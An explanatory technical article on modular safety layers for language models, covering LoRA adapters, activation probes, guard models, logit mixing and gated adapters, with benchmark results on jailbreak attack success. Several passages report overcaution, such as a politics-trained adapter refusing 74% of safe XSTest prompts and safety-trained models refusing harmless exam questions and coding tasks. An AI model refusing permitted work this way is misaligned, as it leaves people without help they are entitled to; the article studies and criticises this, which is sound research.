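# Modular safety layers for language models: adapters and stacked filters on a fixed base model

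## What is a safety layer, and where can it be attached to a language model?

A safety layer is a separable component that changes what a language model refuses, blocks or rewrites while the trained weights of that model, called the base model, stay fixed. Some safety layers are small sets of extra weights inside the base model. Others are classifiers that run on its internal activations, or complete models that check the prompts it receives and the answers it produces. According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), most production systems use this last kind, adding separate guard models that label text as safe or unsafe.

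### From prompt to answer

A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The language model replaces each token with a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of transformer blocks. In each block, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one, and a feed-forward step transforms the result. The vector at a token's position after a block is called a hidden state.

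A final matrix turns the last hidden state into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by dividing e^z, where z is a token's logit, by the sum of the same expression over the whole vocabulary. The software picks either the most likely token or a random one from among the likely tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the full derivation.

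This loop contains no rule about harm. A model refuses when it assigns a higher probability to the tokens of a refusal than to the tokens of an answer. A safety layer therefore has to either change those probabilities or act on the text before, during or after generation.

Inference engines, the programs that run models for many users at once, split the work into two phases, prefill and decoding. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass. For every token, each block computes two vectors, a key and a value, that later tokens will need for attention, and the engine stores them in the KV cache. In decoding, the model produces one token per pass, and the engine reads the cache instead of recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens. *PrefillOnly* (2025) puts the cache at around 12 GB for a 100,000-token request on Llama-3.1-8B, a medium-sized open model, or roughly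 120 kilobytes per token.

When the prompt is long, prefill accounts for most of the time to first token, the delay between a request and the first token of the answer. Many requests open with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, so engines keep the cache for that opening and reuse it. *PrefixBench-H100* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) found that, for a model with 7.6 billion parameters and a shared opening of 8,192 tokens, reuse cut the median time to first token from 345 to 53 milliseconds.

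If a safety layer alters hidden states during prefill, it generally alters the keys and values too, so the engine can no longer use a cache filled by the plain base model. One way to avoid this is Activated LoRA, a kind of adapter that applies only to the tokens after a set trigger sequence.

### The low-rank adapter

Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, and most of its computation consists of multiplying vectors by them. Without an adapter, a matrix W takes an input vector x and returns h = Wx. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, then at Microsoft, proposed to leave W alone and add a second, much thinner path beside it:

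h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, where r, the rank, is small. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands them into a correction of d numbers. The constant α sets the correction's strength. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the adapter initially has no effect on the model's output.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B have 16 × 4,096 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% as many as W. Doubling the rank doubles that share.

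Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a new task requires is simple even where the matrix is not (they called this a low "intrinsic rank"). They were also responding to an older design that inserted small extra layers in sequence, which added 21 to 30% to the time of a pass on GPT-2 medium with one short input at a time. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, a rank of 4 on two matrices per block shrank the file for each adapted version from 350 GB to 35 MB, so a hundred adapted versions would take about 354 GB of storage, including the base model, instead of 35 TB. LoRA worked well enough that Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, call it the standard approach for fine-tuning large models.

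### Merged and unmerged adapters

One of the two ways an operator can run a finished adapter is to merge it into the model, by computing W + (α/r)BA once and storing the result in place of W. The merged model has the same shape as the original and runs at the same speed, which was one of the main attractions in 2021. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting the same product gives W back.

An engine processes many requests together in a batch. After an adapter is merged, they all pass through the same altered weights, so the operator can swap the adapter out only for all of them at once. An unmerged adapter stays in its own pair of matrices. *EdgeLoRA* (2025) describes how the engine computes the base product for the entire batch in parallel, computes the adapter products separately, and combines the two. This lets one request in the batch use a strict adapter, another a looser one, and a third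 none.

Merging has a second problem on models that store their weights at low precision to save memory. Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *EpiLoRA* that rounding removes any change smaller than half the gap between neighbouring storable numbers. If the format can hold 0.50 and 0.52 but nothing between them, a weight of 0.50 with an update of 0.004 rounds back to 0.50. An operator who merges a safety adapter into such a model could lose part of the trained behaviour with no error message.

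Keeping the adapter separate adds more latency than the 0.78% figure would lead one to expect, because the engine has to launch extra small operations at every step. Tran and Yu measured one rank-64 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model serving a single request. It added 16% to latency on a 16-bit base model, 26% at 8 bits and 43% at 4 bits. They were presenting a faster method, and these figures are for the default settings of vLLM, a widely used engine; tuning lowers them. Latency also grows with the number of different adapters in a batch. For a batch of 256 requests to a 3-billion-parameter model, *LoRazor* (2026) reports 21.91 milliseconds per decoding step with 8 different adapters and 48.82 with 128. A provider with one or two safety adapters is far below 128, though customers' own task adapters could raise the number.

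### The places of attachment

Two people might ask the same assistant to write a threat. One wants an anonymous message that will frighten a witness out of testifying. The other wants a stern letter warning a landlord of a court claim unless he returns a deposit. Only the first is asking for help with a crime. The following paragraphs describe how a layer in each possible place would handle both requests.

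The first place to attach a safety layer is inside the weights, as an unmerged low-rank adapter trained on examples of refusals. The adapter changes the hidden states the model computes for the witness request, so that the opening words of a refusal get the highest logits. It also changes the computation for the landlord request, because it acts on every token it is switched on for. With good training, the letter comes out much as before. If training has taught the adapter to react to threatening language in general, the tenant gets a refusal or a weak letter. The adapter produces no verdict that anyone could log or set a threshold on, so its effect can be seen only in the text.

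A layer can also sit beside the model and read its hidden states, which does not change the base model. The simplest version is a linear probe, which computes a score as a weighted sum of activations. If the operator's threshold is 0.8 and the witness request scores 0.97 at the end of the prompt, the engine stops and returns a fixed refusal. If the landlord request scores 0.35, the base model writes the same letter it would have written without the probe. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes such a layer, which scores the user's intent, the safety of the response and the risk of invented facts at every token, so the engine can also stop partway through an answer. By Ant Group's own measurement, the layer adds less than 0.5% serving overhead. Ant Group had to train a separate version for each of 29 open base models, because hidden states in one model do not correspond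 to those in another.

The logits offer another point of attachment. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, a paper from Apple, train a side network that produces its own logits from the base model's hidden states, and mix the two sets:

mixed logits = λ × (base logits) + (1 − λ) × (safety logits)

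At λ = 1 only the base model's logits are used, and at λ = 0 only the safety network's are. Suppose the first word can only be "Sure" or "Sorry". For the witness request, the base model gives them logits of 4 and 1, which makes "Sure" 95% likely. The safety network gives 0 and 5. At λ = 0.5 the mixture is 2 and 3, which makes "Sorry" 73% likely. For the landlord letter, the base model again gives 4 and 1, but the safety network gives 4 and 0, so the mixture is 4 and 0.5 and "Sure" is 97% likely. The operator can change λ at any time without retraining anything. But at λ = 0.5, more than a quarter of random draws for the witness request would still start with "Sure".

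The second set of logits can come from a different model. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses a small safety-trained model, which must share the large model's vocabulary so that the scores refer to the same tokens in both models. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) removes that requirement by translating the scores from one vocabulary to the other at each step. A small judge model then picks the safest of several candidate continuations.

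The last place to attach a safety layer is around the model. A guard model reads the witness request first and labels it unsafe, so the base model never runs. If the guard lets the request through, a second filter can block the finished message before anyone receives it. A corrector, a model or adapter that rewrites harmful answers, might turn the message into an explanation of why contacting the witness is a bad idea. The landlord letter passes both filters unchanged, but the tenant waits longer because each filter needs its own inference pass. If either filter wrongly flags the letter, the tenant gets nothing. An overcautious corrector would probably deliver the letter without the threat of court, which is arguably worse because the tenant may not notice.

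*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) writes the response side of this arrangement as y′ = G(M(x)), where the model M answers the prompt x and the guardrail G filters or modifies the answer. The guardrail needs only text, which explains much of the popularity of guard models. People who use a model through an API, without access to its weights, hidden states or full logits, have no other option. *Safety Beyond the Interface* acknowledges this but argues that such guards miss the richest evidence, which is inside the model.

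*SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails, instead sorts them by whether they act before, during or after the model's processing. Real systems also combine layers attached at different places. Krishna and colleagues use a classifier beside the model as a gate, a component that controls whether another layer acts. The safety logits enter the mixture only if the classifier has flagged the prompt.

### Compared with training the whole model

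The alternative to adding a safety layer is to train safe behaviour into the model's own weights, which adds no computation when the model is later run. Developers typically combine supervised fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer, or with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) treats some such combination as the norm for public-facing models.

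Krishna and colleagues object that whole-model training ties safety and everything else together in one set of parameters. If a new kind of abuse turns up, the developer has to retrain and redeploy the full model, whereas an operator with a guard model or an adapter can replace only that part. Separation also allows different rules for different users of one base model, such as a firm that tests network security and a homework helper for children. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) notes that whole-model training has to be repeated for every new model and takes more resources as models get larger. It also notes that methods that work during decoding often slow the model down and make its answers less useful.

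A safety layer's independence from the base model has limits. A guard model that reads text can work with a new base model right away, but a new base model generally needs a new probe or low-rank adapter, because these are trained for a specific model. The base model itself also stays unchanged, so anyone who can run it without the layer gets the old behaviour.

LoRA is a training method that can fall on either side of this comparison. A developer who merges a safety adapter into the model and ships the result has, for practical purposes, safety-trained the model. Krishna and colleagues use a LoRA-tuned model as their example of ordinary alignment training. An adapter is a safety layer when it stays separate from the model and somebody can still switch it on or off.

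### How to measure a safety layer

A miss is harmful content that a filter lets through. A false refusal is a harmless request or answer that a layer refuses or blocks. Suppose a filter receives 100 harmful and 900 harmless prompts, and blocks 92 of the harmful ones and 27 of the harmless ones. Its miss rate is 8% and its false refusal rate is 3%. When harmful prompts are rare, a filter with these rates blocks mostly harmless prompts. If only 10 prompts in 10,000 are harmful, it blocks about nine of them and about 300 harmless ones.

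Researchers usually measure false refusals on prompts that sound dangerous but are not. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for instance, uses 962 prompts from the OR-Bench collection and 214 from XSTest, and counts both explicit refusals and evasive answers as refusals.

Most filters output a score, and the operator chooses the threshold. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false refusals. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes the filter's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, if two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.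 A high AUC doesn't guarantee a low miss rate at any particular threshold, so an operator who can tolerate only one false refusal in a thousand needs to know the miss rate at the threshold that meets that limit.

The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. It measures the whole system, so a prompt that a guard misses doesn't count as a successful attack if the base model refuses it. Krishna and colleagues tested their alignment layer on Zephyr-7B, an open model without explicit safety training, to isolate the layer's contribution.

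Test results also depend on the method used to judge which answers are harmful. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses a guard model, Llama Guard 3, to judge whether attacks succeed. It finds false refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases instead, because a guard model would correctly label a refusal to a harmless question as safe. Low harm scores can also be misleading. One early version of the Apple side network scored well on StrongREJECT, a test with prompts that seek harmful answers, partly because it had become bad at following instructions of any kind.

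The alignment tax is the loss of ordinary task performance caused by safety training. When Krishna and colleagues tuned Zephyr-7B for safety with LoRA, its StrongREJECT score fell from 0.58 to 0.04 (lower is safer). Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that a judge model marks out of ten, also fell, from 7.07 to 6.37, an alignment tax of about 10%.

A separate layer that acts on every request can lower response quality just as much. With one side network, a retrained copy of the model's last two blocks, the model kept 92% of its MT-Bench score when the network ran all the time. When a gate switched the network on only for flagged prompts, the model kept its full score of 7.07, but the reduction in StrongREJECT score fell from 86% to 81%. On this one model, at least, much of the loss in quality came from applying the safety layer to requests that did not need it.

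## How does a low-rank adapter add safe behaviour to a fixed model?

To train a safety adapter, a developer collects harmful prompts and pairs each one with the answer the model ought to give. That answer can be simple. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) uses reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and pairs each harmful request with the thought "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) takes its answers from a dataset called SafeEdit. GPT-4 wrote these answers, which were then screened with a classifier and corrected by hand. SafeEdit's 4,050 training prompts include 15 types of jailbreak, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals.

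The base model can also write the refusals used to train the adapter. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) added an instruction to refuse to each harmful prompt, kept the answer if a guard model recognised it as a refusal, and trained an adapter to give that answer without the instruction. This makes the adapter less likely to pick up another model's style. The first attempt produced no usable refusal for 8,009 prompts, a fifth of the pool. These may well be the prompts that most need a refusal, so the team retried them with stronger instructions until only 79 still lacked one.

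### From examples to weights

During training, the model processes the prompt and the target answer together. At each position in the answer, it assigns a probability to the token that should come next, and the loss adds up the shortfalls:

loss = −Σ log p(next safe token | prompt and earlier safe tokens)

Suppose the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 5% as the first word of its reply to the witness request. That word adds −ln 0.05, or 3.0, to the loss. At 90% it would add 0.1. The training program calculates how a small change to each number in A and B would alter the loss, then moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss. In the first step only B changes, because B starts as all zeros and changing A has no effect on the output while B is zero.

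In a rank-1 adapter, the simplest case, A is one row of numbers, a, and B is one column, b. The adapter computes the number a·x, which is large when the input x matches the pattern in a, and adds b, multiplied by this number, to the layer's output. After successful training, a·x is large for the witness request and close to zero for the landlord letter, and adding b makes the later blocks more likely to produce the opening words of a refusal. A rank-8 adapter has eight such pairs of rows and columns.

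The developer also has to choose which matrices to adapt. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a method for reasoning models, adapts two of the attention matrices, query and value, at rank 32. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mostly adapted the feed-forward matrices instead. After training, the developer saves only A and B for each adapted matrix. In *CLEAR* (2026), a rank-8 adapter on the query and value matrices of Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 3.41 million numbers, compared with 8.03 billion in the model, so the file takes about 7 MB at 16 bits per number. Training the adapter took 3 hours 18 minutes on one GPU, while training the whole model on the same data took 5 hours 8 minutes and needed 2.7 times as much memory.

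Some developers add harmless prompts to the training data to keep the adapter from refusing everything. For these, López-Ávila and colleagues use a different loss, the forward KL divergence, which compares the adapted model's probabilities p with the base model's probabilities p₀:

KL = Σ p₀ log(p₀/p)

The divergence is zero when the adapter leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged. If the base model gives "Sure" 95% and "Sorry" 5% for the landlord letter, and the adapter shifts these to 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.20. Training then pushes the probabilities back towards the original ones.

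### Training on refusals alone

Mou and colleagues argue that an adapter doesn't need the harmless prompts. They first mixed ordinary data into whole-model training, with three different datasets, and found that bigger safety gains always came with bigger losses elsewhere. So they trained rank-8 adapters on about 4,000 SafeEdit pairs alone. For comparison, they trained all the weights on the same pairs, and again on the pairs plus 12,000 ordinary examples.

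The attack success rates below come from WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, with the guard model Llama Guard 2 as judge. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, MATH-500 is competition mathematics, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. MT-Bench scores are out of ten, and all other results are percentages.

| Model | Training | Attack success | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
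|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none added | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 80.9 |
| | whole model, refusals only | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 |
| | whole model, mixed data | 16.25 | 6.80 | 68.8 | 61.4 | 79.9 |
| | adapter, refusals only | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none added | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| | whole model, refusals only | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.3 | 32.6 | 66.3 |
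| | whole model, mixed data | 15.30 | 7.10 | 63.4 | 42.0 | 64.6 |
| | adapter, refusals only | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 68.4 |
| Mistral-7B | none added | 56.70 | 6.55 | 56.8 | 10.0 | 40.2 |
| | whole model, refusals only | 0.00 | 3.08 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 39.0 |
| | whole model, mixed data | 29.35 | 5.83 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 39.9 |
| | adapter, refusals only | 7.15 | 6.20 | 53.4 | 12.6 | 40.2 |

The adapters cut attack success by 81 to 98% on prompts from a dataset they had not trained on, but they also slightly reduced the models' ability. The losses were under 2% on Qwen and Llama, which Mou and colleagues label as no loss. On Mistral, the adapter lowered the conversation score by 5% and the exam score by 6%. They also tested a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, which needed rank 16 for the best result, and at that rank its MATH-500 score fell from 74.8 to 71.0. The type of training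 matters too, since attack success fell only to 29.4% when they trained the Qwen-7B adapter by direct preference optimization instead.

After whole-model training, the MMLU scores in the table are only 9.3 and 6.3. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25, and forgetting alone can't explain scores this low. Mou and colleagues mark an answer as correct only if it starts with the right letter, and they found frequent refusals of harmless instructions when they read the outputs. Much of the apparent loss of knowledge is probably the model refusing to answer the questions.

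They also tested adapters as patches for newly found weaknesses. They divided the 15 jailbreak types into three groups and added one group per round, as a company might after each round of testing. Attack success on Qwen fell from 40.05% to 32.55%, 21.70% and then 14.55%. On Llama it fell from 18.30% to 10.80%, 5.75% and then 1.50%. No ability score on either model ended more than 4% below its starting value. Whole-model preference optimization over the same rounds left attack success on Llama at 8.65% and lowered its MMLU score by almost ten points. The two approaches differ in both training method and number of trainable weights, so this comparison can't isolate the benefit of the adapter.

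Patching in rounds also ended with a higher attack success rate than training on all 15 types together, which reached 7.80% on Qwen and 0.45% on Llama. The 15 types were fixed in advance, and Mou and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to each patch for future work. An operator who keeps patches as separate adapters would also have to check whether they interfere with each other.

### The orthogonality argument

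Why would training on nothing but refusals leave mathematics alone? The explanation from Mou and colleagues is geometric. Singular value decomposition rewrites any weight matrix as a list of input directions, each with an output direction and a strength:

W = USVᵀ

The columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the output directions, and S holds the strengths. The layer multiplies the component of a vector x along each input direction by the corresponding strength, then outputs the result along the matching output direction. The adapter's update, ΔW = (α/r)BA, has the same kind of decomposition. If the update's input directions are orthogonal (at right angles) to those of W, the adapter produces almost no output for an ordinary input that lies along W's input directions.

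In two dimensions, suppose W's main input direction is (1, 0), an ordinary prompt produces x = (5, 0.1), and a harmful prompt produces x = (5, 3). An adapter with input direction (0, 1) outputs 0.1 for the ordinary prompt and 3 for the harmful one, so it separates them well. If the adapter's direction is tilted towards W's, so that the cosine of the angle between them is 0.4, its output for the ordinary prompt rises to about 2.1.

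To measure this, Mou and colleagues took the eight strongest input directions of W and of ΔW in each attention and feed-forward matrix and computed the cosine for every pair. In the five matrices with the largest values in each model, these values were typically below 0.1 for adapters and generally above 0.4 for whole-model training. The adapters' updates were also larger in most layers, so a smaller change to the weights can't explain why adapters did less damage. Across 400 test prompts, refusal training through an adapter moved the hidden states less than whole-model training did on harmless prompts, and more on jailbreaks.

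The low cosines are weaker evidence than they look. A matrix in a model of this size has thousands of input directions, which together span most or all of the input space, so an update can be orthogonal to the top eight and still overlap with many others. Chance alone would also produce low cosines. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of around 0.016, and the largest of the 14,000 or so comparisons in an 8-billion-parameter model would be about 0.06. The input directions of ΔW all come from A, which is initialised randomly, so if training barely moves A, most of the orthogonality was there from the start.

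Another of the study's experiments counts against that reading because it found differences between subjects, which a random start can't explain. Adapters for programming and finance, each trained on 4,000 examples, had higher cosines than the safety adapter and did more damage to general ability.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a separate safety region and did not find one. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the directions in which alignment or safety training had changed the weights most. They then trained the models further, on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new update that lay along those directions. Both kinds of training were more effective along these directions than along random ones. Removing the directions from a mixed update lowered both mathematical skill and harmfulness.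 They conclude that changing the weights along these directions has a large effect on behaviour of any kind.

This makes it hard to accept the broader claim that low-rank training "decouples" safety from everything else, at least as stated. It doesn't directly contradict the cosine measurements, since the updates that defined the directions came from ordinary alignment and safety training, not from a refusal adapter. An adapter could also avoid the base model's strongest directions even if no region of the weights is reserved for safety.

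### Reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman study mainly reasoning models, which Mou and colleagues leave out. Training a model to reason often weakens its refusals. The usual fix is another round of safety training on the whole model, but this damages its reasoning, a loss they call the "safety tax". To avoid it, they trained rank-1 adapters on three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The adapted models were about as safe on StrongREJECT as models given whole-model training, and their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to those of the original models. The 14-billion-parameter model dropped slightly on programming and the 8-billion-parameter model on a mathematics competition, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved a little.

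They then looked for the smallest adapter that was sufficient. Rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best balance of safety and reasoning. On the 14-billion-parameter model, adapting only the up-projection, one of the three feed-forward matrices, in 16 middle layers out of 48 was enough, though programming scores were slightly worse than with all layers adapted. Mou and colleagues had found that very low ranks reduced general ability more, so rank 1 may not suit every model.

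Xue and Mirzasoleiman support the result with a theorem about a much simpler model, a linear one. Their analysis depends on the intrinsic dimension of a task, which is the sum of the squared strengths in its matrix divided by the largest squared strength. Ten equal strengths give a dimension of 10, and one dominant strength gives a dimension close to 1. If the adapter's rank is at least as high as safety requires, the damage to the original skill is limited by:

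added error ≤ C × (adapter rank − rank needed) / (intrinsic dimension of the original skill)

C is the error of a model that always outputs zero, and the bound leaves out a term that is negligible under the theorem's assumptions. Suppose refusal needs one direction and the adapter has rank 4. If the original skill has an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, the bound is 3/118.5, or 2.5% of C. With a dimension of 15.5 it is 19%, and with 1.2 it is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. On this account, the model keeps its reasoning ability because reasoning is more complex than refusal.

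The proof assumes that the two tasks use orthogonal directions. The two studies of weight directions disagree on this point, so the theorem can't settle it. Direct measurements by Xue and Mirzasoleiman show only a modest separation. In most matrices of the 14-billion-parameter model, rank-4 adapters overlapped less with the original weights than whole-model training did, but sometimes only slightly. They also removed from a finished adapter everything along the 64 strongest input and output directions of the original weights. Safety fell, and they had to scale up what was left to recover it, so some of the refusal behaviour evidently depended on the base model's main directions.

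Their theory predicts that adapters should do worse on models with simpler skills. To test this, they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training, and as predicted, the adapter did not balance safety and instruction-following well. However, Mou and colleagues report success with instruction-tuned models. Their models were at least four times as large, and their training data and ability tests were different. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. Nobody seems to have run both recipes on the same models.

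### Counting the false refusals

Neither study tested for false refusals. They tested conversation, exam knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, using prompts that don't look dangerous, such as geometry questions. An adapter could pass all these tests and still refuse to write the landlord letter. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that their whole-model versions often refused to write code at all, so refusal of harmless work again accounts for at least part of the safety tax.

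López-Ávila and colleagues trained a rank-32 adapter for Qwen3-8B on refusals of political manipulation and targeted propaganda. Although the training covered only politics, the average share of unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But false refusals on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%, so the drop in unsafe answers alone gives a misleading picture of how good the adapter is.

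They trained much more heavily than Mou and colleagues, using 40,293 harmful prompts and up to 12 passes through the data, so the 74% figure may not hold for every adapter trained on refusals alone. But the result shows that a low rank does not usefully limit false refusals. A single direction is enough to make the model refuse every prompt if a·x is large for all of them.

Harmless training data helps a great deal, and the source of its answers matters. With answers to harmless prompts from an outside dataset, false refusals on XSTest were 15.2%. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced them with the base model's own answers to the same kind of prompts, checked by a guard model, the rate fell to 5.2%. They also trained on pairs of prompts that share a topic but differ in intent. On new pairs, refusal of the harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, but refusal of the harmful prompts also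 fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. They report that *ThinkSafe* does better still on the same base model, with unsafe answers at 9.14%, 0.32% and 7.35% on three general tests and false refusals at 1.2%.

### Adapters with a gate

Harmless training data teaches one adapter to behave differently on different prompts. Another option is to let a gate decide how strongly the adapter acts, as Krishna and colleagues did with their side network. *CLEAR* applies this to a low-rank adapter. The model first processes the prompt with the adapter off. A small two-layer network averages the hidden states from three middle and later blocks and computes a score g between 0 and 1. The model then processes the prompt again and writes its answer, with every adapted matrix computing:

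h = Wx + g·ΔWx

Suppose Wx is 2.0 and ΔWx is −3.0 for one output number. If the landlord letter gets g = 0.05, the result is 2.0 − 0.15 = 1.85, close to the base model's value. If the witness request gets g = 0.95, it is 2.0 − 2.85 = −0.85. Later blocks transform these numbers further, so the effect on the logits is not strictly proportional to g, but this example treats it as proportional for simplicity. Suppose the base model gives "Sure" and "Sorry" logits of 4 and 1, and the adapter at full strength would make them 1 and 5. At g = 0.05 they are 3.85 and 1.2, and "Sure" is 93% likely, down from 95%. At g = 0.95 they are 1.15 and 4.8, and "Sorry" is 97% likely.

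The gate and the adapter train together on 261,559 prompts from WildJailbreak's training set, about half of them harmless. Some of the harmless prompts imitate jailbreaks, and the gate's loss gives these more weight because they are easy to confuse with real jailbreaks. A second loss penalises the gate when the scores for a pair of harmful and harmless prompts are too close. With a target gap of 0.7, a pair scored 0.6 and 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.6, and a pair scored 0.95 and 0.05 incurs none. The adapter trains only on the harmful prompts and their safe answers. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, removing the pairwise loss and the other refinements raised false refusals from 9.6% to 14.4% and attack success from 0 to 3.25%.

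For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, *CLEAR* reports these percentages. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and GSM8K consists of school-level word problems in mathematics.

| Version | HarmBench attack success | XSTest false refusals | Refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.25 | 2.8 | 88.5 | 75.06 | 66.76 |
| Whole-model training | 2.00 | 10.8 | 94.0 | 66.34 | 63.86 |
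| Adapter always on | 0.00 | 6.4 | 82.5 | 66.72 | 64.18 |
| Adapter with gate | 0.50 | 4.8 | 92.5 | 73.46 | 63.62 |

The gated adapter reduces attack success from 32.3% to 0.5%, though the always-on adapter did slightly better, at zero. The gate's benefit is in mathematics, where the GSM8K score is 7.1 points above whole-model training and 6.7 above the always-on adapter, although still 1.6 below the base model. On MMLU, the gated version has the lowest score of the four, three points below the base model. The gate presumably opened on many of the exam questions, since the score should hardly have moved if the gate had stayed near zero.

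*CLEAR* counts false refusals, so its evidence that the model stays useful is better than most. False refusals rose from 7 to 12 of the 250 safe prompts (2.8% to 4.8%). An answer counts as a refusal only if it opens with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so a vague or evasive answer passes as helpful. The score on the remaining ability test, TruthfulQA, which checks for common misconceptions, hardly changed. No test covered programming or long conversations.

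Results vary with the base model. On Gemma-2-2B, false refusals doubled from 4.8% to 9.6% and GSM8K scores fell by almost five points. On Qwen2.5-7B, false refusals rose from 4.0% to 6.4%, GSM8K and MMLU scores did not fall, and attack success dropped from 29% to 2%.

The gate's average scores for harmless and harmful prompts are also much closer together than 0.05 and 0.95. In the Qwen2.5 family, its AUC rose from 0.78 on the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 0.96 on the 7-billion-parameter model, so it ranked prompts well on the larger model. But harmful prompts scored on average only 0.09 higher than harmless ones on the smallest model, and 0.24 higher on the largest. With a gap of 0.09, the adapter must act at nearly the same average strength on both kinds of prompt. The smallest model still kept its GSM8K score while its attack success rate fell from 22.5% to 0.25%, but the gate is unlikely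 to be the main reason for that.

The harm from a wrong score depends on whether it is too low or too high. If the witness request gets 0.05, the adapter is practically off and the model answers as the base model would, with "Sure" 93% likely in the example above. This does less harm if the base model already refuses most such requests than if it has no safety training. Even a score of 0.5 would make "Sorry" only 62% likely. If the landlord letter gets 0.95, the tenant will very likely get a refusal, because the adapter was trained only on requests it should refuse. *CLEAR* acknowledges both kinds of error and warns that unfamiliar styles of jailbreak could get past the gate.

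The gate also can't correct itself, because it scores the prompt once and applies the same g to every token of the answer. If a harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer halfway through, the adapter stays off. *SafeRI* (2026), a design for models that take images and text, has a detector that checks the hidden state before each token and switches a low-rank adapter fully on or off. Once on, the adapter stays on for a set number of tokens. While it is off, the model's next-token probabilities are exactly those of the base model, which a gate score of 0.05 can't guarantee. But the detector needs a very low error rate, because a harmless answer of 500 tokens gives it up to 500 chances to switch the adapter on by mistake.

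## What happens when an adapter is removed, reversed or combined with others?

Switching off an unmerged adapter is the only one of these operations with a guaranteed result. The model then computes exactly what the base model would, provided the engine also discards any KV cache it filled while the adapter was on. Subtracting an update from a model, or adding several together, produces weights that nobody trained as a whole, and only testing can show how they behave.

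A merged adapter is harder to remove exactly. In floating-point formats, the gap between neighbouring numbers widens as the numbers get larger, so subtracting the update does not always restore the original weights W. Suppose a format can hold 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54, but nothing in between. Merging an update of 0.024 into a weight of 0.49 gives 0.514, which rounds to 0.52. Subtracting 0.024 then gives 0.496, which rounds to 0.50 instead of the original 0.49. An operator who may want the base model back should keep the original file.

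### Subtracting a behaviour

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, used subtraction to remove behaviour that a model already had. The developer trains a copy of the model on the unwanted behaviour and takes the difference between the two sets of weights, called a task vector:

τ = trained weights − original weights

edited weights = original weights − λτ

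If training on abusive comments raises one weight from 0.30 to 0.34, τ is 0.04 for that weight, and with λ = 0.5 the edited weight is 0.28. The developer chooses λ by trying several values on held-out data. When the copy is trained with LoRA, τ is (α/r)BA.

Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8. A classifier checked 1,000 texts from each version and rated 4.8% of the original model's texts toxic, 57% of the trained copy's, and 0.8% after τ was subtracted from the original model. Subtraction raised perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary writing, only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed nothing, so the direction of τ matters. Training on non-toxic comments instead reduced the toxic share to 1.8%. Training the model directly to make toxic comments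 less likely reduced it to zero but raised perplexity above ten billion, so the model could no longer write coherent text.

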